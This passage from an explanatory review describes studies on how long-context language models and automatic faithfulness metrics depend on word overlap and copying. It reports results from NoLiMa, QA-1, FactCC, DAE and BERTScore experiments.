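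Two-hop questions caused larger drops than one-hop questions. In one two-hop example, the fact is that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat brandade. Answering it requires knowing that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish. Since neither kind of question shares words with the fact, the difference between them reflects the number of inferences rather than overlap. Banerjee and colleagues also asked models to cite the lines they used, which helps distinguish finding the fact from guessing the answer. They placed each fact at four different depths, so its position can't explain the effect of length. But they took their facts from only two of NoLiMa's groups, and measuring the effect of overlap itself would have required a direct question for each fact.

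Small models still have the original problem. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task called QA-1:

| Model | NoLiMa, 4K → 32K tokens | QA-1, 4K → 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% → 17.2% | 86.4% → 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% → 4.0% | 85.2% → 75.4% |

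Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both kept almost 90% of their accuracy on QA-1 as the texts grew longer, but on NoLiMa Qwen2.5-7B kept less than half and Qwen3-4B about an eighth. The two tasks use different questions, so overlap is only one possible reason for the difference. Using the question to adjust how the model handles word positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000. This suggests that part of the model's difficulty was using the text, rather than missing knowledge.

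Two other studies from 2026 relate overlap to accuracy in recent models, but neither measures reliance on matching words between a question and a text. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) varies how closely names in distracting passages resemble the correct name. Across four conditions, greater name overlap was associated with lower accuracy, with rank correlations of −0.26 for Claude and −0.74 for GPT-4.1 and Gemma. Four conditions are too few to support a conclusion, because two unrelated rankings of four items will be identical or reversed one time in twelve. Three of the conditions also had almost no overlap, so the correlation depends partly on how nearly identical conditions were ranked.

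*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) sorts examples by an overlap score, using mathematical problems in texts of 64,000 tokens. The score measures how much of a model's written reasoning consists of copied runs of ten words or tokens. Accuracy fell as copying increased in every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5. For two Qwen3.5 models, accuracy fell to zero in the bins with the most copying, mostly because the models ran out of space before answering.

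Accuracy here is lower on high-overlap examples, the reverse of the usual pattern in question answering. But the overlap score depends on the model's output as well as on the problem. A model may copy more when it cannot solve a problem, so it is unclear whether copying leads to failure or failure leads to copying.

### Metrics that reward copying

Automatic metrics that grade text can also rely on overlap. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined FactCC and DAE, two trained models that judge whether a summary is faithful to its article. They compared both with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article.

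Copying is usually faithful, so even a perfect metric should correlate with density to some extent. Human ratings, the benchmark for how much to expect, had a correlation of about 0.38 with density. The correlation with density was 0.76 for DAE, about twice as high, and 0.59 for FactCC. The two metrics' correlations with the human ratings were 0.38 and 0.36, respectively. Both metrics therefore tracked copying more closely than the human ratings did.

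The researchers then used human ratings of 16 summarisation systems to test how often each metric correctly ranked two systems by faithfulness, which guessing would do half the time. They repeated the test on a hard subset of systems that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 and that copied relatively little.

| Metric | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
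| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC built on ELECTRA | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Accuracy falls on the hard subset partly because systems that all score above 4.5 are hard to rank by any method. The subset also contains few systems, so the percentages are uncertain. The last two rows are more informative because both metrics use ELECTRA and are tested on the same pairs. The adversarial metric was trained to judge faithfulness from a representation that a second component could not use to predict density. It ranked 59.2% of the hard pairs correctly, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary version. Removing information about copying seems to have improved the metric's judgments of faithfulness, although 59.2% is still not far above guessing.

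Durmus and colleagues found a similar pattern in dialogue. They compared two trained metrics with human judgments of whether a reply agrees with a supplied source. Both metrics correlated with density at about 0.51, but with the judgments at only 0.30 and 0.37. The metric that scored 0.30 rates the general quality of replies, while the other was built to check agreement with a source.

Other metrics meant to compare meaning have the same weakness. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write texts that had a lot of shared wording but were not summaries, and scored them alongside the real summaries. BERTScore, which compares the internal representations of words, rated the false summary at least as high as the real one in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, did so in 20%. The texts were designed to mislead, so these results don't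 give the error rate on ordinary summaries. Neither study tested a large language model as the judge.
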